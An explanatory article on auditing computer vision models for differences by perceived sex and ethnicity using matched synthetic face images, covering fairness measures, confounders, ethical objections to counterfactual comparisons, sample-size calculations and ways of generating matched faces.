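# Testing whether a vision model's concept predictions depend on sex and ethnicity, using synthetic face images

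## What a synthetic-face test is and why it was devised

A synthetic-face test measures whether a computer vision model recognises a *concept* equally well in faces of different apparent sex and ethnicity. A concept is anything a person can see and name in an image, such as glasses, a beard, a smile or an expression of pain. Testers make artificial face images that all show the concept, vary the apparent sex and ethnicity, and compare the model's answers.

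In a hypothetical test of a smile detector, the tester chooses two sexes and four ethnic groups (Black, White, East Asian and South Asian), which gives eight combinations, or *cells*. A *generator*, the model that produces or edits the test images, makes 500 smiling base faces and renders each one in all eight cells, for 4,000 images. The eight versions of each base face form a *matched set* and should differ only in apparent sex and ethnicity.

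People then look at the images and report which sex and ethnicity they see, whether the face is smiling, and whether anything else has changed between versions. *Annotation coverage* is the share of images, cells and properties that people have checked. It matters because generators add features nobody asked for, called *artefacts*. For example, a blurred mouth that appears mostly in one cell could make the detector fail there for reasons unrelated to sex or ethnicity.

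The detector then runs on every image and outputs a *concept prediction*, either a score or a yes-or-no answer. Suppose every image has passed the check, and the detector finds the smile in 470 of the 500 images of White women and 435 of the 500 images of Black men (both counts are invented). The *detection rates* are 94% and 87%, so the *gap* between the two cells is 7 percentage points. Before acting on that gap, the tester repeats the comparison on a *real-face anchor*, a set of labelled photographs of real people, because a gap on generated faces may not exist on real ones.

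### How models come to predict concepts

The test needs only images and the model's outputs, so it works on any model that predicts concepts. The source of the predictions still matters because it determines what a gap between groups would damage.

The simplest case is a classifier trained on labelled attributes. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained one to recognise smiling on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. It was right 89.3% of the time, but it missed 11.2% of the smiles on faces labelled male, compared with 5.0% on the rest. It also wrongly reported a smile on 11.9% of unsmiling faces labelled male, compared with 16.5% of the rest. The classifier was therefore biased towards "not smiling" for men and "smiling" for women. If it were used to pick smiling faces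 from a stream of images, one of the uses Denton and colleagues had in mind, it would miss a larger share of smiling men.

Other models have no list of attributes at all. CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced, turns an image into one vector and a piece of text into another, after training on pairs of images and captions. To use it as a classifier, the user writes each candidate answer into a template; the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) gives "A photo of a {object}" as the usual form. CLIP then compares the image vector $\mathbf{i}$ with each text vector $\mathbf{t}_k$ by cosine similarity, which is higher the more nearly two vectors point the same way, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

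$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{i},\mathbf{t}_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(\mathbf{i},\mathbf{t}_j)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies differences between similarity scores. In an invented example, if $\tau$ is 0.01 and a face scores 0.26 for "a photo of a smiling person" and 0.25 for "a photo of a person with a neutral expression", the probability of a smile is 73%. If changing the face's apparent ethnicity lowers the first score by 0.02 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability falls to 27% and the prediction changes from smiling to neutral.

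CLIP's similarity scores do shift between groups, even when the text names no concept. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, measured the similarity between synthetic faces and neutral phrases such as "a photo of a person". Similarities were significantly higher for Asian women, and significantly lower for Black men, than for all other groups. A shift that moves every phrase equally cancels out in the formula above. But people also use CLIP for image search, and the shift does not cancel when a search ranks photographs by their raw similarity to a single phrase.

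Researchers can also look for a concept inside a model built for another purpose. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output) to separate images that show the concept from images that do not. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vector perpendicular to the probe's dividing boundary serves as the concept's direction in the network, which researchers use to measure how much the concept contributes to a decision. A biased concept prediction makes the explanation of that decision unreliable. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the medical example of a direction learned from scans of the majority population, which may be less meaningful for minority patients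 whose physiology differs from the examples.

Such a direction depends heavily on the choice of example images. Astolfi and colleagues derived directions for 41 concepts, including "striped", "leather" and "steeple", once from real images and once from generated ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions for each concept averaged only 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator. A gap between cells may therefore come from the images used to train the probe rather than from the network under study.

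A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of named concepts from the image and then computes its final answer from those predictions alone. A bottleneck model for pain might predict "lowered brow" and "tightened eyelids" and add them up. If it detects a lowered brow less often on one group's faces, it will underrate that group's pain, even if it adds up the concepts the same way for every group. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) shows how much the final answer can depend on the concept predictions. On a medical dataset, replacing just two predicted concepts with their true values cut the error of the final answer from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The design is also attractive for this reason, because a person who notices a wrong concept can correct it.

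A model's predictions can reveal a person's sex even when it makes them from named concepts. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck model that recognises actions such as frying, using CLIP to score concepts that were mostly objects and places. They measured how much the model's predictions revealed about the sex of the person pictured, beyond what the data and chance errors would explain. This leakage was 8.19%, hardly below the 8.68% of a comparable network with no bottleneck, so the concept scores carried information about sex that their names did not suggest.

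### Found photographs and changed faces

The older way to look for such differences is *observational*. The tester collects photographs, sorts them into groups and compares error rates. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

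That result shows that the systems failed far more often on one group of portraits, but not what in the portraits caused the failures. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, pointed out that hair length in these portraits is correlated with skin colour, because almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. Consider a hypothetical classifier that gets 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women wrong, whatever their skin colour. If 70% of the darker-skinned women in a collection have short hair, their error rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%. If 10% of the lighter-skinned women do, theirs is 3.8%. The difference of almost 11 points between the two groups is due entirely to hair length. Hair length is then a *confounder*, a third factor that varies with the attribute under study and affects the outcome.

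With enough photographs, one could compare short-haired women only with other short-haired women. This works only for features that somebody has labelled and for combinations that occur in the photographs, and the parliament portraits lack some of those combinations. Small groups also make comparisons unreliable. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026), an audit of expression recognition on photographs of real children, reports 53% correct for South Asian children and 61% for White children, but it included only ten South Asian children. The models in that audit were also correct less often on open-mouthed faces (46%) than on closed-mouthed ones (69%). Part of that gap came from the mix of expressions, because the children in one dataset had posed surprise only with a closed mouth. After correction for the mix, the gap was 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

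The difficulty is even greater for a smile detector, because smiles themselves vary in found photographs. Denton and colleagues' classifier missed 11.2% of men's smiles and 5.0% of women's, but these error rates don't show why. The classifier may be more likely to miss the same smile on a man, the men in CelebA may smile less broadly, or beards may hide their mouths (the classifier missed 11.7% of smiles on bearded faces).

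An *experimental* test changes one attribute and keeps the others fixed. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated faces in which hair length, skin tone and apparent gender varied independently, so they could produce short-haired, light-skinned women as easily as any other combination. Two classifiers they had trained made more errors on women with shorter hair, but errors on women followed no consistent pattern by skin tone. They did not test the commercial systems of 2018 on the generated faces, so the results do not rule out a skin-tone effect in those systems. The results do show that the two designs can lead to different conclusions about what causes the errors, and therefore to different fixes.

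Matching also removes most of the variation between individual faces, which makes an effect of ethnicity harder to detect when unrelated faces are compared. Hausladen and colleagues used 18,000 synthetic faces: 100 base faces, each in six combinations of race and gender, with 30 variations of each combination in age, smile, lighting and pose. CLIP's scores differed more between base faces in the same group than between versions of the same base face in different groups.

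Observational tests are still useful because they measure how a system performs on photographs of real people, confounders included. If the system fails to detect someone's smile, the error affects that person in the same way whether the cause is skin colour or a beard. Experimental tests are better at finding the cause, provided the generator changes only what the tester intended to change.

### From *Gender Shades* to generated faces

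Generators good enough for the purpose appeared at about the same time as *Gender Shades*. They were *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which two networks are trained against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other classifies images as generated or real.

In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN that takes a race and a gender as part of its input. They used 20,000 images of public figures, 5,000 for each of four groups: Black, South Asian, Northeast Asian and White. The photographs had no ethnicity labels, so the researchers inferred nationality from online biographies and chose people from countries with fairly homogeneous populations. All the White faces came from Australia.

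They also had five online workers check the generator for errors by judging 400 images, 50 for each combination of race and gender. For seven images (1.75%), the majority saw a different gender from the one requested. Average quality was 3.39 on a scale from 0 to 5, with no significant difference between groups. The workers judged only gender and quality, not ethnicity, so this check did not directly support the conclusion that the generator was reliable for race as well as gender.

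McDuff and colleagues then ran two commercial services on the generated faces. IBM's failed to detect a face in 16.9% of the images of Black people, 7.6% of those of South Asians and 4.0% of those of Northeast Asians. But it misclassified gender most often on Northeast Asian faces, at a rate of 20.0%. The other service, SightEngine, missed only 0.13% of faces, none of them Black. The group that fares worst therefore depends on the task and the system, which is a reason to test each concept separately. These comparisons used separately sampled faces rather than versions of one base face, so other differences between the faces could have affected the results more than they would in matched sets.

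Most newer work replaces GANs with generators that follow text instructions, usually *diffusion models*. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise, step by step, into a picture that fits a written description. It can also edit an existing photograph. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) edits face photographs with the instruction "turn the woman into a man" and uses five annotators to filter the results. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses the same instruction for every photograph, varying only the target race and gender, and specifies that background, pose, clothing and expression should stay the same. Editing tools do not always follow such instructions, and *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*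 (2025) notes that they often alter clothing or background along with the requested attribute.

### Why the test speaks of perceived sex and ethnicity

A generated face belongs to nobody, so it has no actual sex or ethnicity. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare it to the *Venus de Milo*, which onlookers call female although it is a block of marble. The face has only a *perceived sex* and *perceived ethnicity*, meaning those that observers report seeing. The attributes requested from the generator are no substitute for these reports. In one of Balakrishnan and colleagues' matched sets, the generator should have produced a woman but people saw a man, and the researchers went by what people saw. Labels from a second classifier are also a doubtful substitute. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared the requested attributes of generated faces with an automatic classifier's output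 and found near-perfect agreement on gender. That is reassuring about the generator, but a generator and a classifier may share an error that a person would notice.

Real photographs raise a similar problem, since the tester rarely knows how the people in them would describe themselves. Buolamwini and Gebru used "female" and "male" for people perceived as women or men, and said that two labels do not capture the complexity of gender. Denton and colleagues refused to manipulate the male attribute at all. They argued that such an edit changes several conventional signs of gender at once, and that publishing it risks endorsing the view that men and women ought to look a certain way. They recommended changing only observable features, such as a beard or make-up. That is sound advice for many audits, but it does not settle how to test whether a product works as well for women as for men. Testers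 who do vary sex can still describe the result accurately, for example by saying that the detector misses more smiles on faces that observers see as male.

Testers also have to choose whether to label faces by ethnicity or by skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race, because people within one racial category look very different and the categories themselves change between countries and over time. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a set of 16,256 found photographs, has labels for sex and ethnicity. It cites two pictures of Barack Obama in which the lighting gave him different skin tones as a reason to label ethnicity instead of skin type. Both objections are valid, so a tester who uses ethnic groups has to record who the observers were and which categories they could choose from, because observers from another country might sort the same faces differently.

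## Choosing the comparison before making images

The tester has to choose the measures, the features to vary, the groups and the number of base faces before generating any images, because the images limit what the test can measure. If every face smiles, for example, the test cannot measure how often a detector detects smiles on unsmiling faces.

### Three measures that can disagree

Each of $N$ base faces has a version in cell $a$ and a version in cell $b$. Let $Y=1$ mean that a face is smiling and $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the detector reports a smile.

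The *flip rate* is the share of base faces for which the detector's answer changes between the two versions:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{Y}_i(a)\neq\hat{Y}_i(b)\right]$$

The flip rate measures whether the detector's answer depends on perceived sex or ethnicity when nothing else changes. A flip rate of zero corresponds to *counterfactual fairness*, which means giving a person the same prediction whichever protected group they belong to (Anthis and Veitch, 2023, *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*). If the detector outputs scores, the tester can instead average the size of the change in score, which picks up smaller effects. For example, if the detector reports a smile at any score above 0.5, a fall from 0.95 to 0.80 changes the score but not the answer.

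The *detection gap* compares the two cells as groups, using only smiling faces:

$$\text{detection gap}=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,a)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,b)$$

The *false-alarm gap* is the same difference on unsmiling faces:

$$\text{false-alarm gap}=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=0,a)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=0,b)$$

When both gaps are zero, the detector satisfies *equalized odds*, a common definition of *group fairness*.

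The three measures can differ for the same detector. Suppose a tester makes a White woman's version and a Black woman's version of each of 500 smiling base faces. The detector finds the smile in both versions of 410 faces, only in the White woman's version of 40, only in the Black woman's version of another 40, and in neither version of 10. It finds 450 smiles in each group, so the detection gap is zero, but the flip rate is 80 out of 500, or 16%. The tester then adds 500 unsmiling base faces, and the detector reports a smile on 25 of the White women and 75 of the Black women, a false-alarm gap of 10 percentage points.

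*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the individual criterion, warns that changes in opposite directions can cancel out in this way, because equal rates constrain only the average effect. Within a matched set, however, a gap cannot occur without flips, because every point of gap requires at least one point of flips. In the earlier invented example, the detector found 470 smiles on White women and 435 on Black men, a 7-point gap. The flip rate could be anything from 7%, if every flip was a smile found on the White woman but missed on the Black man, to 19%, if the detector never missed both versions of the same face.

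False alarms matter even to a tester who cares mainly about missed smiles. Denton and colleagues' classifier was biased towards "not smiling" for men, which lowered both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, so a different score threshold might fix it. If a detector misses more smiles on men and also reports more false ones, it has more trouble telling men's expressions apart, and no threshold will help. A test made only of smiling faces cannot distinguish these two problems. Testing the smile detector for false alarms requires 500 more base faces, all without a smile, and 4,000 more images.

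Some familiar fairness measures do not suit a synthetic test. One is the share of faces labelled as smiling that are actually smiling. If a model detects 90% of smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 10% of the other faces, that share is 90% when half the faces are smiling and 50% when one in ten is. The tester decides how many faces smile, so the result would mostly reflect that decision.

### How a classifier can ignore sex and still miss more men's smiles

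A detector with a flip rate of zero in a matched set can still have different detection rates for women and men in photographs of different people, because hair length can again be a confounder there. Suppose a detector finds 95% of smiles on long-haired people and 80% on short-haired people, regardless of sex (invented figures). Changing a face from female to male without changing the hair never changes the detector's output. But if 80% of the women in a photograph collection have long hair and only 10% of the men do, the detector finds 92% of the women's smiles and 81.5% of the men's.

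*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* proves a limit on the size of such a gap. Let $A$ be sex and $G$ a feature such as hair length, which goes with sex but is not an effect of it. Let $X_Y$ be the part of the image that shows the concept and $X_G$ the part that shows the hair. For a counterfactually fair classifier,

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=y'\mid A=0,Y=y)-P(\hat{Y}=y'\mid A=1,Y=y)\right|\le\sum_{X_Y}P(X_Y\mid Y=y)\max_{X_G,X_G'}\left|P(\hat{Y}=y'\mid X_Y,X_G)-P(\hat{Y}=y'\mid X_Y,X_G')\right|$$

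The left side is the gap between the sexes. The right side is the largest change that hair alone can make to the prediction, averaged over the smiles. In the invented example, the gap is 10.5 points and the limit is 15.

In the proof, a classifier that ignores sex can respond only to the smile and the hair. The proof assumes that smiling men and smiling women have the same mix of smiles, so only hair can make the classifier's predictions differ between the two groups. That difference cannot exceed the largest effect hair can have. The assumption about smiles is strong, because if the men in a collection smile less broadly, a classifier could ignore both sex and hair and still miss more of their smiles.

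The experiments used two collections of face photographs, CelebA and LFW. The concept was blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. The researchers measured flip rates on 230 CelebA photographs and 144 LFW photographs, each paired with an edited version that had passed a human check. On the original test photographs, they measured the group gap as the larger of the detection gap and the false-alarm gap. One training method, *counterfactual pairing*, penalises a classifier for giving a photograph and its edited version different outputs. The researchers' own method trains a new classifier to copy the average of an ordinary classifier's outputs for the photograph and its edited version.

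| Training method | Flip rate, blond hair | Group gap, blond hair | Flip rate, smiling | Group gap, smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 9.2% | 8.7 points |
| Copying the averaged output | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 7.9% | 1.9 points |

Counterfactual pairing removed three quarters of the flips for blond hair, but the group gap rose slightly. That rise may be chance, since the figures are averages of four training runs and the ordinary classifier's gap had a standard deviation of 5.6 points between runs. The averaging method reduced both the flips and the gap, but accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

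To test whether hair length was responsible, the researchers lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 CelebA photographs. This changed 15.3% of answers with the ordinary classifier, 20.4% with counterfactual pairing and 10.9% with the averaging method. A classifier that can no longer use sex as a clue to blond hair apparently relies more on hair length, which carries much of the same information. The researchers also ran an experiment on pictures of animals and vehicles, using visual noise in place of sex and altered contrast in place of hair length so that they could control how often the two occurred together. When they usually did, counterfactual pairing cut the flip rate from 17.9% to 2.1%, but the group gap was 33.2 points, compared with 27.5 for the ordinary classifier.

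Equal group rates do not guarantee few flips either. For smiling, a training method designed to equalise the groups cut the gap between them from 7.7 to 2.2 points, but the flip rate fell only from 18.1% to 16.1%.

The two kinds of fairness coincide in some data. Anthis and Veitch proved that this depends on how the group, the label and the other features came to be related. They tested the result on census income records altered to imitate different sources of bias. When the bias came from selecting people for the dataset based on their label, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfied equalized odds almost exactly, with a difference of 0.002. When the bias came from wrong labels, the difference was 0.091. Photographs rarely come with a reliable account of how these relations arose, so a tester should measure flips and group gaps separately.

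### What changes when perceived ethnicity changes

A request to change a face's ethnicity can alter its skin tone, the shape of its eyes, nose, lips and jaw, its hair and even its clothes. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) distinguishes two ways of changing a protected attribute. In a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparison, only the attribute changes. In a *mutatis mutandis* ("changing what needs to be changed") comparison, the features that depend on it change too. For faces, the tester has at least three versions to choose from:

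| Feature | Skin tone only | Whole face | Face, hair and dress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | varies | varies | varies |
| Shape of eyes, nose, lips and jaw | fixed | varies | varies |
| Hair | fixed | fixed | varies |
| Clothing and head covering | fixed | fixed | varies |
| Smile, age, pose, lighting, background | fixed | fixed | fixed |

The whole-face version suits the main test of a smile detector because people judge ethnicity from more than skin tone, and hair and clothing can cause errors of their own. The skin-tone version helps explain a gap once the tester has found one. The broadest version is closer to how groups differ in real photographs, but a gap in it could come from either a headscarf or the face.

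Hair is the hardest feature to hold constant. Straight blond hair would look unusual on most faces that observers see as Black, and the detector might fail because its training data contained few such combinations. Giving every base face short dark hair reduces this problem, but the result covers only people with short dark hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided choosing a single hair length by making grids of faces with five hair lengths and five skin tones. A tester can then measure the effect of skin tone at each hair length.

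In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) held more fixed by editing photographs of people in various occupations and keeping only the changes within the facial skin region, so the original hair and background stayed in place. They also held smiling and apparent age constant, because an editing model can learn from its training photographs to change these along with sex or race. They then ran four commercial image-labelling services on the edited photographs and found that the labels were generally less sensitive to changes in race than in gender. That comparison covers only cues within the skin region, so it would not detect even a strong response to Afro-textured hair.

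Comparing the sexes also requires choosing which features may change. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* allows nine in its guidelines for checking edited photographs: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline. It also allows changes in make-up, because the editing tool tended to remove it when making women look like men. Facial hair and lipstick alter the area around the mouth, so the main comparison for a smile detector should use clean-shaven faces without make-up. Beards and lipstick should be tested separately.

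### The objection that sex and race cannot change alone

All these designs assume that a tester can change sex or ethnicity and leave everything else unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption misunderstands what sex and race are. They criticize *modularity*, the assumption in causal models that one can alter a single cause-and-effect link without disturbing the others.

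Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants. The difference disappeared within individual departments, because women applied more often to the more competitive ones. A causal analyst would hold the department fixed and look for the remaining direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex as a trait that would mean the same thing in a world where men and women chose the same subjects. In their view, the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex is as a social category, much as belief in the resurrection is part of being Catholic rather than an effect of it.

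They support this with a comparison to attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants because of their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be the kind of discrimination people worry about with sex or race, because earlobes have no social meaning. An analyst who strips sex of its social meaning to isolate it has removed what made the question important.

Other writers object that the comparison is ambiguous. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has rated as high-risk, and consider what it would mean for him to be White. He might have had White parents, or the change might go further back, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that anyone who speaks of the causal effect of a social category must first specify what the category is.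 This matters because, as *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains, fairness criteria for algorithms often rest on a causal definition of discrimination, under which a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes worse treatment.

One reply is that many experiments on discrimination change a signal of race, not race itself. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses a well-known study in which researchers sent employers otherwise similar résumés under stereotypically Black or White names. The names affected how many applicants got a callback. The researchers did not need to decide what an applicant's life would have been like as a member of another race. The result is still evidence of racial discrimination, because employers treat the names as information about race. *Counterfactual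 Fairness* similarly interprets such experiments as changing the perception of race.

This reply fits a synthetic-face test well. The smile detector receives only an image, not information about Bob's parents or neighbourhood. The tester changes specified visual cues and measures the detector's response. But Weinberger points out that whether something counts as a signal of race is partly a social question, which causal analysis alone cannot settle. In a face test, the evidence that the cues signal ethnicity is that observers report a different ethnicity when the cues change.

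In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe a further difficulty that the reply does not resolve. People who see a Black-sounding name may also form beliefs about the applicant's income or criminal record. A researcher who holds those beliefs fixed may remove part of the perception whose effect the study is meant to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject such experiments, but they ask researchers to state and defend what they count as part of perceiving race and what they treat as separate.

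Smiles present the same problem. Suppose 98% of observers see a smile when a particular mouth appears on a woman's face, but only 90% do when the same mouth appears on a man's (invented figures). If the tester keeps the mouth the same, the comparison tests whether sex cues affect the detector's answer, but an 8-point detection gap would match the difference in the observers' own judgements. If the tester broadens the man's smile until observers see it as often as the woman's, the comparison tests whether the detector follows human judgement equally well for both sexes. Any remaining gap then comes from the detector, but the two mouths differ. The tester has to choose one comparison before generating the faces, or run both.

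The objection therefore limits how the tester can describe the result more than it undermines the test. The tester can say that detection fell by 7 points when they changed skin tone and facial shape and kept hair and mouth position fixed, because that describes identifiable images. The images do not support the much larger claim that being Black lowers detection by 7 points.

### Categories, skin tones and cells

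The cues also have to vary along some scale. For sex, Balakrishnan and colleagues let observers choose among five steps between male and female, so that observers could report doubt. For skin tone, the researchers used six classes, following the Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology. Steps like these let a tester check whether detection falls gradually as skin becomes darker or drops sharply at one end. The tester also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for faces that observers place in the middle. Leaving those faces out of the main comparison is simple, but the result then applies only to faces whose sex seems clear.

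A test that uses ethnic groups should also vary skin tone within them. If every South Asian version in the smile test has medium-brown skin, the results may not hold for lighter or darker South Asian people. Rendering each ethnic group in two skin tones would address this but would raise the number of cells from 8 to 16.

Comparing sexes and ethnic groups separately is not enough, because differences can cancel out. Suppose a detector finds 94% of smiles on White women, 86% on White men, 86% on Black women and 94% on Black men. With equal numbers of images in each group, the detection rate is 90% for women, men, White people and Black people, so the 8-point gaps appear only when the four groups are compared with one another.

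More cells also mean more comparisons. Eight cells form 28 pairs, and if the detector treated all eight cells equally, 28 comparisons at the 5% significance level would produce 1.4 false findings on average. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest comparing each group with a single reference group, which would leave seven comparisons. The tester has to name the reference cell before seeing any results, because choosing the best-performing cell afterwards would exaggerate the gaps.

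### How many base faces

A test with too few faces will often miss a real gap. Suppose the tester wants to find a gap between detection rates of 90% and 85%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level (a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists) and 80% *power* (an 80% chance of finding a gap of this size if it exists).

If the two cells contain unrelated faces, the formula that Singh and colleagues give reduces, for equal groups of smiling faces, to

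$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\left[p_a(1-p_a)+p_b(1-p_b)\right]}{(p_a-p_b)^2}$$

Here $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the two detection rates, and the standard normal values are 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. The result is

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times(0.09+0.1275)}{0.05^2}\approx 683$$

smiling faces per cell, or 1,366 images for the pair. Singh and colleagues also show how to divide the images unequally, with more for the group whose results vary more, but here that would save only about ten. If half the images in each cell were unsmiling, each cell would need twice as many, because only smiling faces count towards the detection rate. The unsmiling half would then be enough to detect a difference between false-alarm rates of 10% and 15%, since the formula gives the same number for those rates.

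Matched faces need a different formula, because only base faces with two different answers contribute to the gap. Medical researchers face the same situation when they give two diagnostic tests to the same patients. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a comparison of two questionnaires for cancer patients in Nairobi, used McNemar's sample-size formula:

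$$n=\frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{D}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{D-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

$D$ is the share of pairs that disagree, which for faces is the flip rate, and $d$ is the gap. If the detector finds the smile only in the first version for 8% of base faces and only in the second for 3%, then $D=0.11$, $d=0.05$ and

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96\times0.332+0.84\times0.328)^2}{0.0025}\approx343$$

pairs, or 686 images. The free program G*Power calculates an exact version. According to *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, it needs the share of disagreeing pairs, here 0.11, and an odds ratio, which here is 8/3, or about 2.67.

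The saving depends on the flip rate, which the tester does not know beforehand. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a range for it, which for detection rates of 90% and 85% runs from 5% to 22%:

| Flip rate | When it occurs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | every flip goes the same way | 155 |
| 11% | 8% one way, 3% the other | 343 |
| 22% | the two answers are unrelated | 689 |

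At a flip rate of 22%, matching doesn't reduce the number of images needed. If the generator changes a face so much between versions that the detector's answer on one doesn't help predict its answer on the other, the tester might as well use unrelated faces. A pilot can estimate the flip rate, but it has to be fairly large. If 22 of 200 pilot pairs disagree, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 16%.

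At a flip rate of 11%, the 500 matched sets in the smile test are enough to detect a gap of just over 4 points between two cells chosen in advance. Detecting a 5-point gap requires 343 pairs, while a 2.5-point gap requires about 1,380. If the tester compares seven cells with one reference cell and divides the 5% significance level equally among the comparisons, detecting a 5-point gap in each one requires about 546 matched sets, slightly more than the test has.

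Sample size should be counted in base faces, because 30 variations of one face do not provide as much independent evidence as 30 different faces. Hausladen and colleagues' 18,000 images, for example, came from 100 base faces. The tester also has to allow for rejected images. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, 230 of 720 edited CelebA photographs passed the human check. At that rate, 343 usable pairs would require about 1,070 attempts.

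These calculations are for testing whether there is any gap at all. If the tester accepts gaps of up to 2 points and wants to show that a true 5-point gap exceeds that limit, the relevant difference shrinks from 5 points to 3, and the number of unrelated faces needed per cell rises from 683 to about 1,897. Failing to find a gap is weak evidence of fairness, especially with few faces, so a developer who wants to show that a detector is fair needs a different test. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal audits may reverse the hypotheses, starting from the assumption that the gap is unacceptable and requiring the data to rule that out.

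## Producing matched faces that show the concept

After choosing the cells and the number of base faces, the tester makes versions of each face that differ in perceived sex or ethnicity and, as far as possible, in nothing else. The tester can write separate text prompts, move through the latent space of a GAN, generate a set of linked images, or edit existing photographs.

### Separate prompts for each cell

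The simplest method is to write one text prompt and change only the words for the group. In the smile test, the prompt might be "studio portrait of a White woman aged 35, smiling with closed lips, short dark hair, plain grey background", with seven more prompts for the other cells. The tester also keeps the same *seed*, a number that determines the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, so the same prompt, seed and settings normally produce the same picture.

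Changing one word of the prompt can change the whole picture, not just one feature of the face, even when the starting noise is the same. The noise contains no face. The model forms one gradually as it removes the noise, and the prompt influences every step. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt for a photo of a doctor, where replacing "Hispanic female" with "Asian male" may also change the background. According to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), similar prompts that start from the same noise give images with similar poses, colours and composition, but not necessarily the same details. Two portraits made from the same noise may therefore share a camera angle and background shade but show people of different ages, with different jaws and smiles.

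Fixing the seeds is still worthwhile, because some seeds work better than others. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Determinism of Randomness*, note that changing only the seed can greatly alter how well an image follows its prompt. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for pictures of exactly four objects, and one seed gave 14 correct images out of 16 while another gave three. If each cell had its own seeds, one cell could end up with more faulty images by chance. Using the same list in every cell makes this less likely. The tester should still treat the faces as unrelated when calculating the sample size. In the earlier example of a 5-point gap, that means 683 faces per cell instead of 343.

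Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, used separate prompts to make 10,710 images for work on pain detection. They used the commercial generator Ideogram 2.0 with its "magic prompt" option switched off, and gave it a list of things to leave out, such as hats, glasses and hands. They varied ethnicity by naming nationalities, such as Nigerian and Gabonese for Black faces. Because the prompts were separate, each group consists of different invented people, and the dataset allows comparisons between groups but not between versions of one face.

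Faces were also much more alike in some groups than in others. Taati and colleagues compared the faces within each group using a face-recognition model, which gives a similarity near 1 for two pictures of the same person. Among East Asian women, 5.7% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 0.3% among White men. This was partly because the prompts used nine East Asian nationalities and 43 White ones. But women's faces were more alike than men's in all five ethnic groups, which the number of nationalities does not explain. Near-duplicate faces, like variations of one base face, add less to the effective sample size than distinct faces do.

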